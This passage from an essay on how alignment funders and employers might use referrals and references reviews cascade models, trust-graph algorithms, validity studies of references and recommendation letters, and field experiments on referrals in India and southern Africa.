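Bolte and colleagues suggest telling employers whether each applicant has already had a chance through a referral. An alignment funder could similarly ask applicants who knows their work, and treat the answer "nobody here" as missing information rather than a bad sign.

They also show that referrals can be wasteful. If several people refer the same candidate, she gets more offers and can bargain for better pay, but employers learn about fewer people, and so find less talent, than if the same number of referrals were spread over more candidates. People mostly refer others like themselves, so a group that starts with more jobs also gets more of the next round of referrals, and its advantage persists.

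Casella and Hanaki find that firms often keep hiring through connections even when workers without a referral can take an exam that productive people are more likely to pass. This holds over most of the range they studied, although the exam usually gives more accurate information. Unless an exam is extremely precise, it must be expensive enough to deter weaker candidates from taking it. People who pass it then expect higher pay, so firms can save money by hiring an employee's acquaintance instead. Sometimes the saving is large enough that firms keep using referrals from employees who are likely to recommend the wrong type of worker. A test that is both cheap and precise is the most likely to displace referrals, and a good work test might come close to that in some jobs.

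Outsiders also can't count on the network to seek them out. *The Old-Boy Network and the Young-Gun Effect* (Taylor 2000) models a closed group whose members protect themselves from cheats and incompetents by seldom dealing with unproven outsiders. When one member takes a risk on a newcomer who turns out well, all the others gain a trustworthy partner without taking the risk themselves. Each member therefore prefers to let someone else go first, and the group recruits too few people. The "game of chicken" among Manifund's regrantors was a mild case of this, involving applicants whom everyone already liked.

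Some of these models make testable predictions. For example, *Matchmaker, Matchmaker* (Simon and Warner, 1992) argues that if referrals reduce employers' uncertainty, people hired through them should start on higher pay, get smaller raises and stay longer. The section on field experiments discusses tests of this kind.

### Cascades

When funders decide one after another, good information can get lost even if everyone is honest and nobody double-counts. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) show how this happens in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

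Suppose a project is as likely to be good as bad. Each funder forms a private impression that is right 80 per cent of the time, and can see what earlier funders decided but not why. The first funder follows her own impression, so the second can infer it from her decision. If his own impression agrees, he does the same as she did. If it conflicts, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose both fund the project and the third funder has a bad impression of it. The first grant offsets her impression, and the second is also some evidence in the project's favour, so she does best to fund it too. She would have funded it whatever her impression, so the fourth funder learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, which is called an *informational cascade*.

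After two funders, there is a 72 per cent chance that a cascade has started in the right direction, a 12 per cent chance that it has started in the wrong direction, and a 16 per cent chance that none has started. However many more funders follow, the group ends up wrong about 14 per cent of the time, which is only a little better than the 20 per cent error rate of a single funder. Nine funders who wrote down their impressions separately and took a majority vote would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time.

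A cascade can also lead to rejection. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who leans towards rejecting a paper after learning that another journal turned it down. A second rejection then makes the next journal even more likely to reject it. Funders who tell each other about rejected applicants face the same danger. Linch's cases show why they share this information, but a funder who hears only that three others said no can't tell whether all three independently found fault with the project or one did and the other two followed.

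Funders can correct a bad cascade by sharing their reasons along with their decisions. If each funder could see the others' impressions, a run of bad ones would eventually outweigh two early grants. Even a little shared evidence helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that when each person is right 75 per cent of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. If, on average, one extra piece of evidence becomes public over those thousand decisions, the figure rises to 86 per cent, and with ten pieces it rises to 98 per cent. Cascades break easily because they rest on so little evidence. A possible example is a village in New Mexico where 60 per cent of growers had adopted a high-yielding hybrid corn by 1947. Two years later only 3 per cent still grew it, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse.

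The order in which people speak also matters. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows and their own knowledge goes unused. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that it may be better for the least informed to go first, though they doubt this would happen by itself. A grant committee could arrange it by asking its most senior member to speak last.

Real funders can learn somewhat more from each other than the people in this model, who can only say yes or no. The paper cites a result by Lee (1991) that people who can choose from a continuous range of actions generally converge on the right one. Others can therefore learn more from the size of a grant than from the fact that it was made. The S-process lets them learn more still, because Recommenders enter graded valuations and can discuss their reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer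 and colleagues, 2024) reviews three decades of later work, which has found that watching others can produce anything from efficient pooling of knowledge to a complete halt in learning.

### Computing trust from a graph of vouches

If vouches pass through chains, a computer could in principle use all the chains together to give everyone a score. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed the EigenTrust algorithm (2003) to do this for file-sharing networks, where some users passed off bad files as good ones. An account scores highly if accounts with high scores trust it. Because each score depends on other scores, the computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores stop changing.

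In a small example network, Ruth is a *seed*, an account that the designers trust from the start. She vouches for Sam and Tara, Sam vouches for Ruth and Tara, and Tara vouches for Ruth. In each round, every account passes on 80 per cent of its score, divided equally among those it vouches for, and the other 20 per cent returns to Ruth. An attacker creates two fake accounts that vouch for each other. The table gives each account's share of the total trust before and after the attacker persuades Tara to vouch for one of the fakes as well as Ruth.

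| Account | Tara vouches only for Ruth | Tara also vouches for a fake |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 51% | 32% |
| Sam | 20% | 13% |
| Tara | 29% | 18% |
| First fake | 0% | 20% |
| Second fake | 0% | 16% |

At first the fakes' praise for each other leaves their scores at zero, because no trust reaches them from Ruth. After one careless vouch from Tara, they hold over a third of the total, and the first fake outscores Tara. They keep passing the same trust back and forth, losing only the 20 per cent that returns to Ruth each time. Without that return, they would eventually hold all the trust. But creating a thousand more fakes would not increase their combined share, because all their trust still has to come through Tara.

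Advogato, a website for free-software programmers that Raph Levien launched in 1999, limited the damage more directly. Its members certified one another, and the software treated trust as a fixed supply that flowed outwards from a few seed members. Each accepted member used up one unit and could pass on only a limited number more. If Tara can pass on two units, at most two of the fakes she certifies will get in, however many the attacker creates. To get more fakes accepted, the attacker has to deceive more real members, or behave well for long enough to earn their trust and then abuse it.

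Neither algorithm can detect whether two vouches are independent. If Sam vouches for Tara only because Ruth did, Tara's score still rises. Both also give a score of zero to an able newcomer whom nobody in the network has met, as they do to an isolated fake.

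## How well references predict performance

Psychologists have measured how well references predict performance at work. References do help, but the average one is much less informative than one from the hypothetical referee in the theory section, who endorsed 80 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones.

### Validity and range restriction

Researchers measure how well a selection method predicts performance by its *validity*, the correlation between people's scores on it and their later performance. A validity of 0 means the two are unrelated, and 1 means performance rises exactly in step with the score.

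Suppose a research group has eight candidates and scores their references from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). The table shows these scores and how well each candidate would perform if hired, on the same scale.

| Reference score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Across all eight candidates, the validity is 0.62. If the group hires the four with the best references, their performance averages 6, while the other four would have averaged 3, so the references helped it choose well. But the group sees only the performance of the people it hired, and among them the correlation is 0.42, a weakening called *range restriction*.

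Researchers can correct a validity estimate for the narrower spread of scores among people hired if they know how much selection narrowed it. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, show that hiring the top half of a large pool on one measure cuts the spread of scores on that measure to 60 per cent of what it was. The usual correction then raises the observed validity by about two-thirds. The correction should be far smaller if the employer chose people by another method. Even if interview scores and reference scores correlated at 0.5, hiring the top half on interviews would leave 92 per cent of the spread in reference scores.

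Researchers also adjust for errors in measuring performance. Most studies rely on a supervisor's rating, and two supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at only about 0.6. To correct for this disagreement, researchers divide the observed validity by the square root of 0.6, which raises a validity of 0.20, for example, to 0.26.

### What the studies found

Hunter and Hunter (1984), in *Alternative Predictors of Job Performance*, combined ten correlations between reference checks and supervisors' ratings, covering 5,389 people. The average validity was 0.26 after adjusting for errors in the ratings. It was 0.27 for predicting how long people stayed, 0.23 for success in training and 0.16 for promotion, but each of these three figures is based on three correlations or fewer. They also summarise a review by Reilly and Chao (1982), which found validities of 0.17 for reference checks and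 0.21 for experts' recommendations.

If an employer takes the half of its applicants with the best references, a validity of 0.26 means that about 58 per cent of them will perform above the average for all applicants. Choosing by lot would give 50 per cent. Of the 260 people whom the theory section's referee endorsed, 80 were strong. With a validity of 0.26, the 260 applicants with the best references would include only about 42 strong ones, so a good reference would raise the chance that someone is strong from 10 per cent to 16, not 31. (These figures assume that references and performance both follow a bell curve.)

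*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) used the same 0.26 when comparing 19 ways of choosing staff. Sackett and colleagues later lowered many of the other figures because earlier researchers had overcorrected for range restriction. Those researchers had often calculated the correction from studies in which employers selected people on the measure being tested, then applied it to studies in which employers selected people some other way.

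The estimate for ability tests started as an average correlation of 0.28 with job performance, rose to 0.36 after the adjustment for rating errors, and reached 0.51 after the correction for range restriction. But the employers in those studies had not used the test scores to choose anyone, so there should have been little restriction to correct. The revised estimate, which includes other studies, is 0.31.

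The table compares references with four common methods. In a *structured interview*, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers, while an unstructured one is closer to a conversation. A *work sample* is a test in which candidates do part of the job.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
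| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Reference check | 0.26 | Not revised |

Sackett and colleagues list references among the methods with too little information, and did not revise the figure for them. A like-for-like comparison therefore has to use the older column, where references rank last and are about half as predictive as a structured interview, a work sample or an ability test.

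The real gap is probably smaller. Hunter and Hunter mention adjusting the reference figure for rating errors but not for range restriction, so it seems not to have had the correction that inflated the figures for interviews and ability tests. If 0.26 is about right, references predict performance slightly less well than ability tests and may even predict it better than an unstructured interview. But that figure is very uncertain, because it is an average of ten correlations that are more than forty years old.

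Some psychologists think the revised estimates correct too little. Sackett and colleagues tested this by assuming more indirect restriction than they considered likely, along with less reliable supervisor ratings. The estimate for ability tests rose only to 0.36, well below 0.51.

### What references add to other evidence

Most alignment employers check references after an interview or a work test, so they need to know how much a reference adds to those. Schmidt and Hunter calculate that adding reference checks to an ability test raises the validity from 0.51 to 0.57. The calculation assumes that references and ability are uncorrelated. If they correlated at 0.3, as Schmidt and Hunter report for ability tests and structured interviews, the combined validity would be only about 0.52. After a hard test, a referee may therefore add more by saying that a candidate finishes what she starts than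 by saying that she is clever.

Even a weak predictor can be worth using when people differ greatly in how much they produce. According to Schmidt and Hunter, a manager or professional who is better than 84 per cent of colleagues produces about 48 per cent more than the average one. By their formula, an employer that hired the tenth of applicants with the best references would get about 22 per cent more output per person than one that hired at random. Hiring the top tenth on a structured interview with a validity of 0.42 would give 35 per cent more than random hiring. By the same formula, references would be more useful in research if researchers' output varies even more than that of other professionals.

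A correlation also barely reflects how useful references are for preventing rare disasters. Suppose one applicant in 200 has faked data, and a call to a former colleague reveals it. Catching that person hardly changes the correlation between references and performance across all 200, but it could save a small group from ruin. Linch's cases from the Long-Term Future Fund mostly concern using references to avoid such disasters, which the validity studies don't test.

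### What makes a reference more informative

Interviews provide the clearest evidence that asking everyone the same questions helps. In the revised estimates, structured interviews have more than twice the validity of unstructured ones. Structure may help reference calls less, because a referee who wants to help the candidate can still do so when answering a planned question. But a caller who asks every referee the same questions and scores the answers can at least compare candidates fairly. OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, estimates that a structured phone call takes only about 20 minutes and recommends at least three contacts.

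How much the referee has seen of the candidate also matters. Hunter and Hunter describe a 1955 study by Ricciuti of 324 US Navy midshipmen who rated one another. Their ratings had an average validity of 0.23 when made on a summer cruise and 0.30 when made during term. The cruise was more like the job they were training for, but the midshipmen worked in different parts of the ship and saw little of one another, while in class they could all watch each other. A supervisor who worked beside a candidate every day in an unrelated field may therefore be a better referee than an alignment researcher who met her at two workshops.

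Asking several referees helps if they judge independently. If one referee's rating has a validity of *r*, and any two referees' ratings correlate at *a*, the average of *k* ratings has a validity of

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*a*)).

If three referees' ratings each correlate with performance at 0.26 and with one another at 0.3, their average correlates with performance at 0.36. If the referees have all discussed the candidate and their ratings correlate with one another at 0.8, that figure falls to 0.28, so the second and third calls add little. Confidential ratings can help, because referees who don't see one another's answers can't copy them.

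Most employers combine references with everything else they know by forming an overall impression. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared this with using a fixed formula and found that overall impressions were consistently and substantially worse at predicting performance at work and in education. A hiring manager could decide in advance how much the reference score will count, to avoid giving too much weight to one memorable phone call.

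### Letters of recommendation

Letters differ from reference calls in that the reader usually can't ask follow-up questions and the candidate has usually chosen the writer. NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014) points out that candidates don't ask people who dislike them and many people decline to write a weak letter, both of which filter out criticism.

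*A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) found that letters generally had a weak positive correlation with later performance. They did add some information about who would finish a degree, an outcome that depends heavily on motivation. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, a review of how universities choose graduate students, describes the gain over grades and test scores as minor, both for finishing a PhD and for later ratings by academic staff. Letters correlated at only 0.14 and 0.08 with the verbal and quantitative parts of the GRE, the standard American test for graduate applicants, so they measure something different from the test, though not very well.

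The evidence is thin. As NeoAcademic notes, no analysis in the paper combined more than 16 studies, and most combined five or six. The studies also had to turn each letter into a number, so admissions staff who read letters for a general impression may learn less from them. NeoAcademic suggests scoring each letter from 1 to 10 and averaging that score with the other measures.

Predicting performance from a letter is hard partly because the letter reflects its writer as well as the candidate. If letters mainly reflected the candidate, two letters about the same person would be more alike than two letters by the same writer about different people. *Rethinking Graduate Admissions* cites a study by Baxter and colleagues (1981) as evidence of poor agreement between raters, and NeoAcademic says that the writer's personality may influence a letter more than the candidate's ability does. As with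 reference calls, this matters less when the reader already knows the writer's habits.

In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) found that referees who wrote several letters had more influence on economics PhD admissions from 2013 to 2019 than those who wrote one, and that their assessments were more informative. This fits the theory that referees are more careful when they expect to deal with the same reader again, though frequent writers may also know more about good students.

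Rare remarks may be more informative than general warmth. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* (2014) found that very few features of letters at one medical school predicted how students did. Students were more likely to enter an honour society if their letters called them "the best" among their peers or came from an employer or supervisor. They were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class if their letters contained comments that weren't positive. Because the study checked many features, some of these links may be due to chance, and they need confirming elsewhere. They are plausible, though, because a writer can call only one student the best and has little reason to invent a criticism.

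Readers also struggle to discount praise that they know is exaggerated. In an experiment by Nicklin and Roch (2008), described in *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, people were more likely to hire candidates with inflated letters even when they knew the letters were inflated. Irrelevant details such as the candidate's sex and looks also affected their judgement. In studies of applicants for academic jobs, Madera and colleagues (2009, 2019) found that letters about women contained more faint praise, hedging and other remarks that raise doubts. Some of these remarks were associated with a lower chance of being hired. The review cites limited evidence that standard forms reduce such differences.

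AI writing tools probably make tone and length even less useful as clues. A long, warm letter used to show that the writer had spent an hour on it, but now it may have taken a minute. Checkable facts, and comparisons with a named group or a stated number of students, should be less affected.

### From ordinary jobs to research posts

Most of these results come from ordinary jobs and university courses, and there are good reasons to doubt that the exact figures apply to alignment research. How well a measure predicts performance can depend on the kind of work. In Schmidt and Hunter's older estimates, the validity of ability tests ranged from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in professional and managerial ones. Ten correlations are too few to show whether the validity of references varies in the same way.

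Doing well on a course is also different from doing good research. According to *Rethinking Graduate Admissions*, the quantitative part of the GRE correlates at 0.25 with ratings by academic staff but only at 0.08 with research output (both before correction). A letter that predicts who will finish a PhD may likewise be a poor predictor of who will have important ideas. A former research supervisor can describe how the candidate chose problems and responded when experiments failed, which neither a test nor a teacher's letter shows. This is a reason to expect research references to predict research performance better than ordinary ones, but this reasoning is not a measurement of how well they do.

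Research is also harder to score. Sackett and colleagues cite a finding that supervisors' ratings of the same worker correlate at 0.60 in simple jobs and 0.48 in complex ones. Agreement about alignment research may be lower still, because experts disagree about which problems matter. If so, a reference could predict a researcher's performance quite well and still correlate weakly with anyone's rating of it.

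An alignment group that used its own records to test how well references predict performance would also run into range restriction, because it could only measure the performance of people it hired. Suppose references have a true validity of 0.26, and the group hires the 5 per cent of applicants with the best ones. Among those hires, the correlation between references and performance would be about 0.10. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing that from zero, the group would need records on about 780 hires, which is more than the total number of technical researchers at AI safety organisations in 2025.

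## Field experiments on referrals

A group that hires only people with good references never learns how the others would have done. Economists have avoided this problem by hiring every applicant, or by handing out grants by lottery, and then comparing the people others recommended with the rest. They ran most of these experiments among shopkeepers, casual workers and borrowers in India and southern Africa, in settings very different from alignment research. But the experiments test assumptions that the theory section had to make, for example that referees know who is able and will say so even when it could hurt a friend.

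### Whether people know who is good

*Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information* (Hussam, Rigol and Roth, 2022) studied 1,345 owners of very small businesses in Amravati, a city in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Many were tailors, hairdressers and grocers, and the owners earned about $2.50 a day. The researchers grouped each owner with about four near neighbours. Behind a privacy screen, each owner ranked the whole group by how much a $100 grant would raise each person's monthly profits. A lottery then gave grants to a third of the owners, so later differences between winners and losers can be attributed to the money.

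The average grant returned 9.4 per cent a month, but the return was 24 to 30 per cent among owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third. A funder who gave only to that third would have got roughly two and a half to three times the average return.

The neighbours also knew things that an application form would miss. Hussam and colleagues collected details of each owner's household and business, and these predicted returns well. But among owners with similar details, those whom neighbours ranked in the top third had monthly returns 18 to 36 percentage points higher than those ranked in the bottom third. No panel judged the same owners, and one might also have done well. Fafchamps and Woodruff (2017), whom Hussam and colleagues cite, found that the judges of a business plan competition could identify fast-growing firms.

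The estimates are imprecise. In the 2020 draft, the average return measured by household income had a standard error of nearly 7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from slightly below zero to over 20 per cent. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis and reproduced the main findings, but found a minor coding error that affected the estimates in one of the main tables.

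Some owners may also exaggerate their profits to both their neighbours and the researchers, which would make the neighbours seem better informed than they are. The lottery removes most of this problem because it made such owners about equally common among the winners and the losers. Checking alignment references against a later reviewer's opinion offers no such protection, because a researcher who talks well may impress both the referee and the reviewer.

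These neighbours knew one another well and had visited each other about 22 times in the previous month. But knowing someone well is not always enough to make a good referral. Beaman and Magruder (2012), in *Who Gets the Job Referral?*, paid 561 men in Kolkata more than a typical day's income to answer a survey and solve four puzzles. In one, they had to fill a grid with coloured squares so that no colour appeared twice in a row or column. The researchers then offered each man a fee to bring back a male friend or relative who would be good at the task, and 72 per cent did.

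While the friend worked, the man who had brought him predicted how many puzzles he would solve without a mistake. Most of the men were optimistic, and the average prediction was 3.5 out of four. Among men who had done better than average themselves, a friend they expected to get everything right did about 0.8 standard deviations better than one they expected to get everything wrong, roughly the gap between the middle of the field and the top fifth. Among men who had done worse than average, predictions had no detectable relation to the friend's score.

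Able men were better judges of their friends, and did not simply have abler friends to choose from. Montgomery's model assumes that able workers tend to know one another, but the men's scores and their friends' scores correlated at only 0.15. An employer in Kolkata could therefore have learned little about a friend from the referrer's score, and would have needed the referrer to choose well. However, Beaman and Magruder could not rule out that the less able men also knew fewer able people.

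### What people say when something is at stake

In Amravati, the researchers also asked owners to rank one another on income, assets and likely profits. They told half the groups that the answers were only for research, and the other half that whoever ranked highest would get extra tickets in the grant lottery. With tickets at stake, the correlation between the rankings and the truth fell by 30 to 34 per cent. A similar fall would reduce a reference check's validity from 0.26 to about 0.18.

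People mostly shifted their rankings in favour of themselves, their families and their close friends rather than locally powerful people. Everyone started with 20 tickets, and the winner of each ranking got only one more, although participants didn't know how many extra tickets to expect.

This result qualifies the 24 to 30 per cent return. The owners ranked one another on what they would do with a grant before anyone mentioned extra tickets, so the figure applies to rankings people give when they think nothing depends on them. Nobody measured how much of the gain would remain if the owners knew that their rankings decided who got the money, and referees in alignment nearly always know this about their recommendations.

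Beaman and Magruder tested whether money could make referrers choose more carefully. Some men received a fixed fee of 60, 80 or 110 rupees for bringing a friend. The researchers promised others 60 rupees plus a bonus of up to 20 or 50, depending on how well the friend did. Before the friend started, they announced that they would pay the full bonus whatever his score, so that the referrer had no reason to offer him a share in return for extra effort.

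Able men's friends scored about as well as other men's friends when the fee was fixed, but clearly better when the men were offered the 50-rupee bonus. With that bonus, each standard deviation increase in a man's own score went with an extra 0.37 standard deviations in his friend's score. Age, education, occupation and two short ability tests did not explain the difference, so a recruiter reading CVs would probably have missed these friends. The 20-rupee bonus had no clear effect.

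The larger bonus also changed whom people brought. They became 8 percentage points more likely to choose a coworker and 7 points less likely to choose a relative, which only about one in seven had done before. The less able men made the same switch, but the friends they brought did no better. These men seem to have tried to find someone good but not known who would do well.

Beaman and Magruder's model explains both results. A referrer has one friend who seems able and another, perhaps a cousin, whom he would rather help. His impressions are right with probability *β*, and he gets a bonus *P* if the friend turns out to be able. The friend who seems able earns him the bonus with probability *β*, and the cousin with probability 1 − *β*. If helping the cousin is worth an extra *s* to him, he chooses the friend who seems able only when

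*P* × (2*β* − 1) > *s*.

Suppose helping the cousin is worth 20 rupees. A man who is right 80 per cent of the time gains 0.6 × 50 = 30 rupees on average by passing over the cousin for a 50-rupee bonus, so he does. For a 20-rupee bonus he would gain only 12, so he brings the cousin. A man who is right 60 per cent of the time gains only 10 rupees even from the larger bonus. A man who is only guessing gains nothing on average, so no bonus will change his choice.

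A fixed fee doesn't appear in the formula, because the referrer gets it whoever they refer. Raising it may even do harm. Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned referral programmes to stores in a grocery chain, and found that larger bonuses brought in more referrals but worse ones. The programmes were still worthwhile, reducing staff turnover by 15 per cent. Most of the reduction came from workers who had not been referred. They stayed longer too, apparently because employees liked having a say in hiring.

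Referrers can also mislead by staying silent. Hussam and colleagues describe a study by Rigol and Roth (2020) in which loan officers withheld useful endorsements of borrowers who were ready for larger, more flexible loans, until their employer paid them for endorsing. A research lead who doesn't want to lose a good junior colleague has a similar reason not to mention her to a funder.

### Paying for honesty without knowing the outcome

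A performance bonus works only if somebody can measure performance. In Amravati, the researchers could estimate the average return for a group of owners but not for any individual owner, so they couldn't pay people for correct rankings. Instead, they used the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum, a payment rule by Witkowski and Parkes (2012) that scores each answer against other people's answers.

In a simplified case, Asha, Bina and Chitra each answer yes or no to whether their neighbour Dev would use a grant well, and each predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. Bina predicts 60 per cent. If Asha says yes, the rule raises Bina's prediction by 40 points to 100 per cent, and if she says no, it lowers it by 40 points to 20 per cent. The rule then treats the adjusted figure as the probability *p* that Chitra says yes, and Asha earns 1 − (1 − *p*)² if Chitra does and 1 − *p*² if she doesn't.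 Asha also earns a score for her own prediction of the others' answers.

If Asha thinks Dev would use the money well, she will expect Chitra to have noticed too. The table assumes she then puts the chance that Chitra says yes at 80 per cent, and otherwise at 40 per cent.

| Asha's real opinion of Dev | Average score if she says yes | Average score if she says no |
|---|---|---|
| He would use it well | 0.80 | 0.48 |
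| He would use it badly | 0.40 | 0.72 |

Asha does better by telling the truth in both cases, and nobody has to find out what Dev did with the money. But if everyone expects everyone else to praise him, Bina will predict nearly 100 per cent. Asha's answer can then hardly change the forecast, so she gains almost nothing by being honest. The rule also can't correct a mistake that all the neighbours share. SFF's budgets for Speculators, which depend on the Recommenders' opinions, have the same weakness.

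In Amravati, the payments made people's reports about others substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and friends, but had little effect on what people said about themselves. The researchers never explained the formula to participants, and told them only that people who reported their true beliefs would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage. The experiment therefore shows that a modest reward for honesty can work when people believe in it, but not what would happen if they studied the formula, as alignment researchers probably would.

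The researchers also made some groups show their rankings to one another. This improved accuracy when nothing was at stake but had no effect when lottery tickets were at stake. Hussam and colleagues caution that the estimate is noisy, but it gives some reason to doubt that publishing a regrantor's reasons, as Manifund does, is enough to prevent favouritism.

### Whether referred workers do better, and why

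Pallais and Sands (2016), in *Why the Referential Treatment?*, ran three experiments in an online labour market. The sample was 1,266 people in the Philippines and the United States, according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Referrals in an Online Labor Market*. Pallais and Sands hired some workers, asked them to refer others, and hired everyone who applied, with or without a referral. Hiring every applicant avoids the range restriction found in ordinary hiring records. In a 2014 version of the paper, Pallais reported that the referred workers performed better and were less likely to leave.

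Referred workers might do better because their friends chose well, because they work harder to avoid embarrassing those friends, or because the friends help them. Pallais and Sands tested the second explanation by having people check an airline website every other day for 12 days, according to the AEA RCT Registry. They randomly assigned referred workers to one of two arrangements, one of which minimized the referrer's influence. They found no evidence that referred workers tried harder for their referrer's sake. Referrals did contain information about performance and persistence that the workers' profiles lacked, and referred workers did particularly well when they worked directly with their referrer.

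The difference in output is smaller at ordinary companies. In a 2015 study, Burks, Cowgill and colleagues compared referred and other workers at nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology. On most measures they were about equally productive, though referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred high-tech workers produced more patents. Referred workers were also much less likely to quit. Pieper and colleagues, in *Referral Hire Presence*, cite the study's estimate that referred workers brought in 21 to 39 per cent more profit. Burks and colleagues could calculate profit only for call centres and trucking. Since output was similar, much of the extra profit probably came from referred workers staying longer.

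Burks and colleagues traced the difference in profits to workers whom highly productive employees had referred, so the referrer mattered, as in Kolkata. But the firms chose whom to hire and referrals weren't random, so referred and other workers may have differed in ways the records don't show.

In *Referrals*, Bryan, Karlan and Zinman (2015) separated the effect of choosing a reliable friend from the effect of pressuring that friend to repay. They worked with a lender in South Africa that gave 4,408 borrowers a card to pass to a friend. The lender promised some borrowers 100 rand (about $12) if it approved the friend for a loan. It promised the others the same amount if the friend repaid on time, which gave them a reason to pick someone reliable.

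After approving a friend's loan, the lender phoned the person who had made the referral. Some referrers were due a bonus only if the friend repaid. The lender unexpectedly paid half of them at once, which removed their reason to press the friend to repay. It unexpectedly offered half of the other referrers another 100 rand if the friend repaid. This table gives the share of loans that the lender wrote off. Each cell is based on about 60 loans.

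| Incentive after approval | Chose a friend for approval | Chose a friend for repayment |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for repayment | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Bonus for repayment | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Once a referrer stood to gain from repayment, losses fell by about 10 percentage points, whichever way they had chosen the friend (compare the rows). Losses were slightly higher in the right-hand column than in the left, although chance could easily explain that, so the table gives no evidence that people could choose more reliable friends when it paid them to.

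The money alone can't explain this, because the bonus was only 100 rand and the saving on an average loan was about 500. Bryan and colleagues think the referrers put pressure on their friends. They don't claim that everyone was better off, since the pressure may have been unpleasant.

This is weak evidence that friends can't screen borrowers. Only 245 borrowers got loans through the scheme, and the pooled results are consistent with any effect of screening from a 4-point fall in losses to a 12-point rise. The lender also had credit scores for every applicant. It approved 55 per cent of referred applicants, compared with 23 per cent of people who walked in, so friends may have known who was creditworthy without knowing anything the lender didn't. Another possibility is that borrowers with good credit tend to have friends with good credit. Like the men in Kolkata, people with a reason to choose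 carefully referred fewer relatives and more colleagues and fellow churchgoers.

A regrantor's track record likewise reflects both their choice of grantees and their later influence on them. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland before funding him, and a regrantor may keep advising a grantee for months. If the project succeeds, the regrantor may have chosen well or helped afterwards. Both are useful to a funder, but only skill at choosing is a reason to trust the regrantor's judgment of someone they will never work with.

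### Who gains and who loses

Referrers can choose well among the people they think of and still leave out able people they know. Beaman, Keleher and Magruder studied this in *Do Job Networks Disadvantage Women?* (2018), during a recruitment drive for a firm in Malawi. Men referred few women when they could refer anyone, but they were able to find qualified women when asked specifically for them.

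The men therefore knew qualified women but didn't refer them. A funder that asks for "anyone good" may likewise miss people its contacts would have named if asked a narrower question, such as who is the best researcher they know outside the usual cities. The Malawi experiment tested this only for women, but the question takes little time to ask.

References can also help people who have no connection to the employer. Abel, Burger and Piraino (2020), in *The Value of Reference Letters*, sent South African employers applications for low-skilled jobs, some with a letter from a former employer. The letters increased callbacks by 60 per cent, mostly because women got more callbacks. They also helped employers choose more able applicants. When Abel and colleagues encouraged job seekers to get and use a letter, more women got interviews and jobs.

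J-PAL's *The Role of Reference Letters and Skill Accreditation* lists three experiments in Gauteng province, with 441, 1,267 and 498 job seekers aged 18 to 34. The team developed a standard reference letter for former employers to use. RESEP, a South African research group, describes the letter as cheap and easy to introduce.

University letters, by contrast, add little to grades and test scores. Letters probably helped the South African employers more because those employers had so little other information. An alignment employer who has set a ten-hour work test is more like the university, since it already has other evidence about applicants. A funder deciding which of several hundred unknown applicants to consider further is more like the South African employers, and a short standard assessment from a former supervisor might help unknown applicants most at that stage.

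### How far the results apply to alignment

In all these experiments, researchers could measure the outcome fairly soon. The puzzles took minutes, the typical loan lasted nine months, and the researchers in Amravati finished their last survey about a year after the grants. An alignment funder can't pay referees based on whether a research idea matters in ten years. It could reward them if a grantee delivers the promised work or a new hire is still doing well after a year, but referees would then have a reason to recommend dependable people with modest plans over people whose ideas might fail.

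Funders could also try to recreate the conditions in which people in Amravati answered honestly, perhaps by asking researchers once a year, when no application is pending, to rank the colleagues they have worked with. This would probably work best the first time, because once people knew that the rankings affected grants, they would have the same reason to favour their friends as the owners who were told about the lottery tickets.

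The finding that good workers make better judges is harder to apply to alignment. The participants in the Kolkata experiment had all just attempted the same puzzles, so the researchers knew who was good at them. But experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so they will also disagree about whose judgement to trust. A funder can at least prefer a referee who has done similar research to one who is merely well known.

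The experiments also measured averages over hundreds of people, while many alignment funders care most about a few exceptional projects and a few dangerous ones. A sample of 1,345 shopkeepers and tailors can show that neighbours identify the more productive third, but not whether they would recognise the one person in a thousand who will found a new field, or warn anyone about a fraud. The closest these studies come to measuring original research is counting the patents that referred workers produced in high-tech firms, and those data come from company records rather than an experiment.

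## Connected judges and formal review in science

Academic science resembles alignment research much more than the settings of the referral experiments do, and universities and funders keep records of who judged whom. Economists have used those records to ask whether a judge who knows a candidate chooses better than one who doesn't.

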